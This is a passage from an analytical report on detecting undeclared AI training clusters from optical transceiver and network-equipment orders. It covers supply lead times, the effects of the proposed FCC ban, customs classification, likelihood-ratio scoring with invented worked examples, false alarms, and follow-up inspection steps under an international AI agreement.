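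A long lag is weaker evidence against a back-end than it may seem, because a builder who fears a shortage will take optics whenever they are available, perhaps long before the building is ready. Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000, its four modules cost $2,400, and both last five years. A month idle wastes about $833 of the accelerator's value but only $40 of the modules'. Having the modules a year early therefore costs $480, which is less than leaving the accelerator idle for three weeks.

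A government hiding a cluster would probably conceal the accelerators most carefully. An analyst might then see only modules and switches arriving together, which would look the same as a new cloud front-end.

### What the shortage does to both measures

LightCounting estimates that demand for high-speed data-center optics exceeds supply by about 30%. The main bottleneck is the production of indium phosphide lasers, and the machines that make their wafers are also on long back order. If every buyer received the same fraction of its order, a buyer of 5,000 modules would get about 3,850 on time. At four modules per accelerator, an analyst who mistook that delivery for the whole order would estimate 960 accelerators instead of 1,250.

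Long-distance equipment is also late. RETN says that orders that once took about three months now take 12 to 15, and some take 18 or more. In May, Signal Integrity Journal (2026) reported that suppliers' backlogs were growing. By the third quarter, according to Carroll, some suppliers were quoting delivery dates in 2028.

Orders at Ciena, one of the largest suppliers, have moved well ahead of deliveries. Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar* reports that the company entered 2026 with about $5 billion of unfilled orders and was "essentially sold out" for the next quarter. That backlog was 3.7 times its quarterly revenue of $1.35 billion. Insider Monkey's *Ciena (CIEN) Has $8.5 Billion in Backlog* gives a more recent quarterly revenue of $1.67 billion, so the backlog has grown to $8.5 billion, or about five quarters of sales.

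Rationing can also reverse the patterns an analyst expects. If an AI builder wants 40,000 modules at once but the supplier can ship only 10,000 a quarter, the deliveries score 1, like those of a cloud company with steady replacements. A carrier that wanted 100 modules every quarter may receive all 400 in December, for a score of 4. Carroll suggests that carriers may have more trouble getting equipment than the large cloud companies, which can secure supply years ahead.

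Some orders never become deliveries. During the pandemic, Ciena saw signs that stock was piling up in its customers' warehouses, and customers asked to delay or cancel orders. *Ciena电话会*, a Chinese-language report by 鲍, reports that Ciena's managers said in June 2026 that this was no longer happening and that customers were installing the equipment straight away. Ciena has an interest in reassuring investors and mainly sells long-distance equipment, so the managers' statement is only weak evidence about short-reach modules.

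### An order that runs until 2030

Long-term supply agreements put even more time between orders and deliveries. One example is a four-year agreement for 800G modules that begins in December 2026, which Applied Optoelectronics confirmed in its November 24 release, *AOI Announces Multi-Year Long-Term Agreement with Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer* (2026). Under the terms reported in Semiconductor Today's *AOI announces multi-year long-term agreement with tier-1 hyperscale data-center customer*, the customer must buy at least $1.5 billion of 800G modules in 2027 and $0.7 billion of laser diodes in 2028 and 2029.

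By order date, all $1.5 billion of modules fall in the last quarter of 2026, so the customer would score 4 for that year if it bought nothing else. By delivery date, the score depends on how quickly production grows. Equal quarterly deliveries in 2027 would score 1, while deliveries that rose from $150 million in the first quarter to $300 million, $450 million and $600 million would score 1.6. A gradual rise is more likely, because Applied Optoelectronics plans to start shipping American-made products in the first quarter and increase volume during the year.

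At $600 each, the minimum purchase comes to 2.5 million modules. The published terms don't list the modules' destinations, and the customer may not have chosen them yet. A company helping a government hide a cluster could divert 5,000 modules, or 0.2% of one year's supply under an agreement of this size, and the signing date would not reveal it.

The analyst also has to separate commitments from forecasts. The customer's forecast implies more than $10 billion of purchases over the four years, but only $2.2 billion is guaranteed. The manufacturer says the additional sales depend on expanding its factories and securing further commitments. It also expects some of the lasers to go into co-packaged optics from 2028, so a count of plug-in modules would not include them.

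Similar agreements may be common, but the public evidence is limited. Applied Optoelectronics says this agreement is its second with a large cloud company, and the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog warns against generalizing about the whole market from one press release.

### False peaks from the proposed transceiver ban

Buyers may also order early because they fear a new regulation. On August 4, 2026, *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to ban imports of new Chinese transceivers. Reuters' sources said officials might still change or drop the plan. Aman Mahapatra, a consultant, still advised companies to secure the optics for everything they planned to build through 2028 before the ban was published. He also expected panic buying to use up non-Chinese suppliers'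 capacity.

The FCC then completed a rule on equipment approval in September and left transceivers out, according to 권 (2026) in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported the same outcome in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. A company that had followed the advice could have ordered two years' worth of optics early in anticipation of a restriction that the FCC did not impose.

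Suppose a cloud company normally orders 10,000 modules a quarter. In August 2026, it brings forward its orders for the first three quarters of 2027. Its quarterly orders for 2026 are then 10,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 10,000, which gives a score of 2.3 instead of 1. In 2027 it orders nothing until the last quarter, when it returns to its normal 10,000. Its score for that year is 4, the same as for a single large cluster. If the supplier delivers 10,000 modules every quarter, the delivery score stays at 1 in both years.

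A ban can create a peak in orders at some suppliers even if total demand doesn't change. 권 reports that Chinese companies shipped about two thirds of the world's transceivers in 2025. If buyers moved a tenth of that business elsewhere, the other suppliers' orders would rise by 20%. A verifier who could see only non-Chinese suppliers' records might mistake that rise for a sign of new construction.

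There are no published figures on how many buyers stocked up in August, so the size of any false peak is unknown. The fear of a ban may also return. The FCC's Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk now restricts whole categories of foreign-made technology (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*). But the FCC can also retreat quickly, as it did in August when it narrowed restrictions on foreign power inverters that it had announced in July (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*).

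An analyst can check for a policy peak by comparing the buyer's orders with those of the rest of the market. If most buyers in a country double their orders in the same quarter, a buyer that also doubles its orders needs no special explanation, but one that increases its orders eightfold does. An AI agreement could also cause a policy peak, because ordinary companies might stock up before its reporting rules took effect.

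### Delivery and installation dates

Delivery dates are more reliable than order dates because orders can be canceled or based on optimistic forecasts. The number of modules delivered also limits how large a cluster can be at any time. If a site has received 1,250 of its 5,000 modules and needs four per accelerator, its back-end can connect only about 312 accelerators. Inspectors who know the delivery schedule can estimate how long they have before the site reaches a treaty limit.

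Delivery dates may not show when modules are installed, because buyers can store them. Suppose an AI builder and a cloud company each order 5,000 modules in early 2026, and both receive 1,250 in every quarter of 2027. The AI builder stores its modules until the accelerators arrive in December, then installs them all. The cloud company installs each lot as it arrives, so the two buyers differ only in their installation dates.

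| Dates used | Peak-to-mean for the AI cluster | Peak-to-mean for the cloud front-end |
|---|---|---|
| Order, 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Delivery, 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| Installation, 2027 | 4 | 1 |

Installation dates are harder to obtain. Each module stores its serial number, which a switch can read when a technician plugs the module in, so an inspector with access to the switch logs could learn when the network went into service. The owner of a secret site controls those logs, so the verifier may have to rely on signs outside the building, such as a new power connection or a jump in electricity use. If the modules went to a warehouse first, shipping records may show when they left and where they went.

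Like the grades for transceivers and switches, the grades below are judgments, and they use the same scale. They apply to the shortage of late 2026. In a market with short lead times, a peak in order dates would be more informative.

| Timing evidence | Against a cloud front-end | Against telecom and other long links | Against a conventional supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in order dates | Weak | Weak | None |
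| Thousands of modules delivered to one address in one quarter | Weak | Strong | None |
| Thousands of modules installed at one site in one quarter | Moderate | Strong | None |
| Optics and accelerators arriving within a month of each other at a site that rarely receives accelerators | Strong | Strong | None |

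## Judging a whole order: a worked example, likely errors and next steps

Most orders have some features that point to an AI back-end and others that don't. An analyst can work through them in six steps:

1. Clean the record, so that it counts each module once and under its real type.
2. Set aside equipment for long-distance links.
3. Look for server-side modules and calculate U/D, the ratio of a leaf's capacity toward the spine to its capacity toward the servers.
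4. Check when and where the goods arrived.
5. Combine the evidence into odds.
6. Compare the result with the sites the country has declared.

The table shows three invented orders. The first is for 17 racks of GB300 accelerators, wired as in Cisco's design, with about 2% spare modules. The second is for 800 cloud racks of 32 servers each, and the third is for the 1,000 km carrier route with 20 wavelengths. The analyst sees only the entries below the headings.

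| | AI cluster | Cloud front-end upgrade | Carrier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800G modules | 5,000 | 4,800 | 40 |
| Module types | 1,250 flat-top and 3,750 finned, all 500 m | All finned, 500 m | 800G ZR+, over 1,000 km |
| Switches or routers | 88 switches with 64 ports | 800 rack switches, 38 spines | 2 routers |
| Other equipment | 600 copper cables | 25,600 copper cables | 2 multiplexers, amplifiers for 12 huts |
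| Deliveries | One address, one quarter | One address, four quarters | Two cities and 12 huts, one quarter |

### Cleaning the record

In raw customs data, the AI cluster's modules might first appear as 8,100 items. Suppose the analyst added the exporting and importing countries' datasets together and so counted one batch of 2,500 modules twice. Another 600 items are the copper cables. Subtracting the 2,500 duplicates and the 600 cables leaves the true figure of 5,000 modules. At four modules per accelerator, the raw total would have suggested 2,025 accelerators instead of 1,250.

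Copper cables are easy to mistake for optics. In *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 3901-24-131277* (2024), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified copper cables with OSFP plugs under tariff code 8517.62 because the plugs perform the cables' main function. The agency also called the plugs transceivers. By the same reasoning, optical modules belong under that code too.

The code also covers most of the other equipment an analyst would want to tell apart. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a network switching device from China* (2019) assigns it to a 648-port InfiniBand system, and the agency's *The tariff classification of an ethernet switch from China* (2025) assigns it to an Ethernet switch for the payments company Verifone. *Information for ruling 600008976* (2023), from the British tax authority HMRC, assigns it to a device that carriers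 use to route wavelengths.

Product descriptions help only if they include the model. The five modules in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of Octal Small Form Factor Pluggable transceiver modules* (2026) share one general description, although they differ in speed (800G or 1.6T) and reach (500 meters or 2 kilometers). The country of origin can also mislead. In *The country of origin of optical communication modules* (2026), the agency treated modules with a circuit board from China and optical parts from Taiwan as Chinese. An analyst looking for a Taiwanese supplier's shipments should therefore search by the supplier's name.

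Accelerator deliveries, which matter for the timing check, are just as hard to find by code. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that GPUs often cross borders inside servers or graphics cards, so the code for GPUs alone misses most of them. Countries also classify the same goods differently. The United States and Taiwan both reported roughly $13 billion of trade with each other in July 2025 under three computer codes. The United States put most of it under the code for processing units, while Taiwan put more under each of the other two. Adding the three codes together avoids part of this problem but also includes equipment unrelated to AI.

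Some contracts list several products as one item. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a Peking University contract for a single "lot" containing an NVIDIA InfiniBand switch, a Dell storage system and a Huawei server. The stated purpose was medical AI. The analyst has to separate the products in such a contract before counting anything.

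### Setting aside long links

The second step rules out the carrier's order, because all 40 modules are coherent and the order includes amplifiers for huts along a route.

The analyst should still record the addresses at both ends, since a route of this size could carry gradient traffic between two training sites. If neither address has received large numbers of short-reach modules or accelerators, the analyst can stop investigating the order.

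The other two orders contain only 500-meter modules and go on to the next step. If an order contains both kinds, the analyst should judge each kind separately.

### Server-side modules, U/D and timing

In the first order, the 1,250 flat-top modules probably go into servers, which gives the servers 1,000 terabits per second. The 3,750 finned modules go into switches and total 3,000 terabits per second. S/D is therefore 3 and U/D is 1, as expected for a back-end without oversubscription. The spares don't change these ratios because the buyer ordered them in the same proportions.

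The second order has no server-side modules, so the analyst has to work out the servers' capacity from the copper cables. At 200G each, 25,600 cables carry 5,120 terabits per second. Half of the 4,800 modules are at the rack end of the uplinks, with a capacity of 1,920 terabits per second, so

U/D = 1,920 ÷ 5,120 ≈ 0.38.

If the cables came from another supplier and don't appear in the records, the analyst can still compare the number of modules per switch, which is fewer than six in the cloud order and 57 in the AI order.

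The AI cluster's modules all arrive in one quarter, while the cloud company receives 1,200 a quarter for a year. This difference is weak evidence during the shortage of late 2026.

### Turning features into odds

The analyst combines the evidence by multiplying the starting odds by each feature's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the feature is in AI back-end orders than in other orders.

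For the first order, suppose the ratios are 1.2 for the short reach, 8 for the server-side modules, 5 for a U/D near 1 and 2 for the delivery in one quarter. These values are assumptions that roughly follow the earlier grades, with a slightly cautious figure for server-side modules. Starting from the market odds of 3 to 1, the result is

3 × 1.2 × 8 × 5 × 2 = 288,

or 288 to 1 in favor of an AI back-end.

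That calculation is valid only if the features are independent, meaning that among orders for the same use, having one feature doesn't make an order more likely to have another. In practice the features are linked. A company that pays for 800G at every server, perhaps for fast storage, will usually pay for matching capacity between its switches. The invented counts below show how much this matters.

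| Features of the order | Out of 100 AI back-end orders | Out of 100 other orders |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side 800G modules and U/D near 1 | 72 | 8 |
| Server-side 800G modules only | 8 | 2 |
| U/D near 1 only | 18 | 10 |
| Neither | 2 | 80 |

Server-side modules appear in 80 AI orders and 10 others, a ratio of 8. A U/D near 1 appears in 90 AI orders and 18 others, a ratio of 5. Multiplying these ratios gives 40, but both features appear in 72 AI orders and 8 others, so the true combined ratio is 9. U/D therefore adds almost nothing once the analyst knows about the server-side modules, raising the ratio only from 8 to 9.

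Without real counts, the safest course is to keep one feature from each overlapping group. Reach overlaps with the server-side modules too, since nearly all flat-tops are short-reach. That leaves the server-side modules and the timing:

3 × 8 × 2 = 48.

Odds of 48 to 1 are a probability of 48/49, or 98%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If the analyst starts at 1 to 20, perhaps because the country has no known AI industry, the same evidence gives 16 to 20, or 44%. Errors in the ratios also matter more when the starting odds are low. If the ratio for server-side modules were 4 instead of 8, the first result would fall only from 98% to 96%, but the second from 44% to 29%.

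The cloud order has neither of the two main features. In the table, that is true of 2 AI orders and 80 others, a ratio of 0.025. If 60% of AI orders and 30% of other orders arrive in a single quarter, then 40% and 70% don't, which gives a ratio of 0.57 for the spread-out deliveries. From 3 to 1, the odds fall to

3 × 0.025 × 0.57 ≈ 0.043,

or about a 4% chance of an AI back-end.

An AI builder that uses copper between servers and leaf switches would be harder to recognize. Its order would have a U/D near 1 but no server-side modules, like 18 AI orders and 10 others in the table. If it were delivered in one quarter, the combined ratio would be 3.6. The analyst would then put the probability of an AI buyer at 92% starting from the market odds, but at only 15% starting from odds of 1 to 20. U/D is the main evidence here, so the analyst shouldn't drop it.

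### False alarms

Hidden clusters are probably rare, so most of the orders that even a good test flags will be ordinary. Suppose a country's records contain 1,000 ordinary orders and 5 for hidden clusters. A test that catches 90% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary orders will produce 4 or 5 correct flags and 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct.

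This doesn't contradict the 98% for the first order. That figure is the chance that an order is for any AI back-end, in a market where most of the equipment goes to such networks. Here, the analyst is looking for undeclared clusters.

The figure of five in about a thousand is invented, and real estimates are rough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that China, if it began a year in advance, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power under a treaty without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the United States enforces the treaty competently, and it measures computing power rather than orders. It still suggests that an analyst should expect very few hidden clusters among many lawful ones.

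A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it relies on different evidence. With the same error rates as the first, it would keep about 4 of the hits but only 2 or 3 of the false alarms, so more than half of the remaining flags would be correct. Testing U/D after checking for server-side modules would remove far fewer false alarms. In the table, 8 of the 10 ordinary orders with server-side modules also have a U/D near 1, so about 40 of the 50 false alarms would remain.

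How strong the evidence must be before the verifier acts depends on the cost of each mistake. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden radio signals, gives the standard rule. If correct decisions cost nothing, the verifier should act when the likelihood ratio is at least

(odds against a hidden cluster) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

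In this example, the odds against a cluster are 200 to 1. If missing a cluster is 100 times as bad as sending a needless request for documents, a request is justified at a likelihood ratio of 2. If missing a cluster is only 10 times as bad as a needless inspection, an inspection requires a ratio of 20. A flag from the test has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 5 = 18, which easily justifies the request but falls just short of justifying the inspection.

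### No test on real orders

Nobody appears to have published a test of this method, or a similar one, on network equipment orders whose real use is known. The 90% and 5% error rates are therefore as hypothetical as the likelihood ratios.

The closest work concerns other goods. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) screened 100,000 trade records to help enforce the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The software looked for unusual prices per kilogram, very large shipments and vague descriptions. It marked 1,288 shipments as high priority, about 1.3% of the records, which is a manageable number to review. But the method had no confirmed violations to learn from, so the result shows how much work customs officers would have, not how often the software is right. *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal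 Timber Trade* (2022) faces the same problem with shipping documents for wood products.

Labels are scarce because customs officers open few shipments. *GraphFC* (2023), a paper on customs fraud, assumes that far more shipments lack labels than have them and notes that inspection rates above 90% are rare. The labeled shipments may also be unrepresentative, since officers tend to open suspicious-looking ones.

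A company can label its own purchases more easily. Bai and Qiu (2023), in *Automatic Procurement Fraud Detection with Machine Learning*, tested neural networks on more than 50,000 samples from the Chinese delivery company SF Express. They described each purchase by nine features and concluded that the models were useful but needed improvement. This is some evidence that purchase records can reveal more than a reader would notice, though detecting fraud inside one company is very different from detecting an undeclared data center.

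Small samples are a weakness even when researchers know the right answers. The satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed every site below 10 megawatts, but the sample included only four, ranging from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Public procurement records could provide a first set of labeled orders. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records, of which over 540 name specific accelerators. One is for a 474-node computing cluster. Researchers would need to find the matching network equipment orders, then have an analyst judge them without seeing the buyer or the accelerators. They would also need similar records for cloud upgrades and carrier routes.

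The test would have to be fairly large. If an analyst correctly identified 18 of 20 AI clusters, the true catch rate could be from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 ordinary orders with no false alarms. A determined buyer can also obscure the purchase record, so good results on open purchases wouldn't guarantee the same on secret ones.

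### Matching the order to a declared site

A positive result means the order is probably for an AI cluster. It doesn't show that the buyer will train a model, because companies that only run finished models buy the same equipment. The research group Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it and how much, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

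Most AI clusters are also lawful and belong to well-known companies. According to Epoch AI (2026), NVIDIA has disclosed that about half of its data-center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. The analyst should therefore check whether a declared site explains the order before suspecting anyone.

A match requires the right address, dates and size. Suppose the country has declared a site with 16 GB300 racks at the delivery address of the first order. Those racks need 4,608 modules, and 2% spares would add 92, for a total of 4,700. The order contains 300 more than that, which is enough for another rack, since each needs 288. The buyer may keep more spares than usual, or it may have installed an undeclared seventeenth rack. The records can't show which, but the difference is a reason for an inspector to count the racks.

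The verifier should also keep a running total of the modules ordered for each site. If three orders of 5,000 modules list the same 16-rack site, each looks reasonable alone, but together they exceed the site's needs by more than 10,000 modules. Some of the later purchases may replace failed modules, so the verifier should allow for a realistic failure rate.

Tracing an order to a company is easier than tracing it to a building. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners but located the facilities for only 15%, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that further work could leave around a million chips without a known owner. *Introducing Plan A* reports a more optimistic estimate by the AI Futures Project that the United States and China could together find 98.5% of existing chips, partly from chip companies' customer records. The remaining 1.5%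 of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, enough for more than 240 clusters of 1,250. Optics orders could help find some of these, because a verifier may have records of the modules even where the chip records are incomplete.

If no declared site explains the order, the declarations may be incomplete, as such records usually are. C4ADS (2026) counted only the restricted chips named in Chinese government documents and Asian trade data, and concluded that its totals were almost certainly too low. Declarations can also have gaps for ordinary reasons, such as a late form or an outdated address.

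### What to request next

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish checks that a state can do alone from those that need the other side's cooperation. It makes sense to start with the first kind. If the supplier is outside the suspect country, the verifier can ask it for the exact delivery address and the serial numbers without alerting the buyer. The address may be a declared site or a warehouse. If it is a warehouse, the verifier can then ask for the onward shipping records.

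Serial numbers let an inspector check whether the modules are really at the site that is supposed to have them. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 modules went elsewhere. An inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those modules has a

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of picking at least one that is missing. The switch logs can help too. Copper cables with OSFP plugs also contain an identifying chip, so the logs may reveal server links that the purchase records missed.

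Power data can show whether a site of the right size has started up. Koopmanschap and Barten give 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The first order's 17 racks equal about 2,750, so they would draw roughly 2.8 megawatts, or less if newer accelerators are more efficient. The load should also stay nearly flat day and night. But cold-storage buildings, telephone exchanges and ordinary data centers have flat loads too, so power data is most useful when the analyst already has an address and a delivery date. A rise of 2 or 3 megawatts a few weeks after the modules arrived would help justify a visit.

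During a visit, inspectors can count the accelerators and racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. To rule out forbidden training, the operator would keep a register of what the chips did and show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. This accounting matters even for a cluster as small as the one in the first order. At similar efficiency, that cluster could complete DeepSeek-V3's training, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours, in about six weeks.

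The country may refuse the visit. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. That would be fair only if the agreement limited how often the verifier can demand access and protected companies' secrets, because with error rates like those in the example, most flagged buyers would be innocent.
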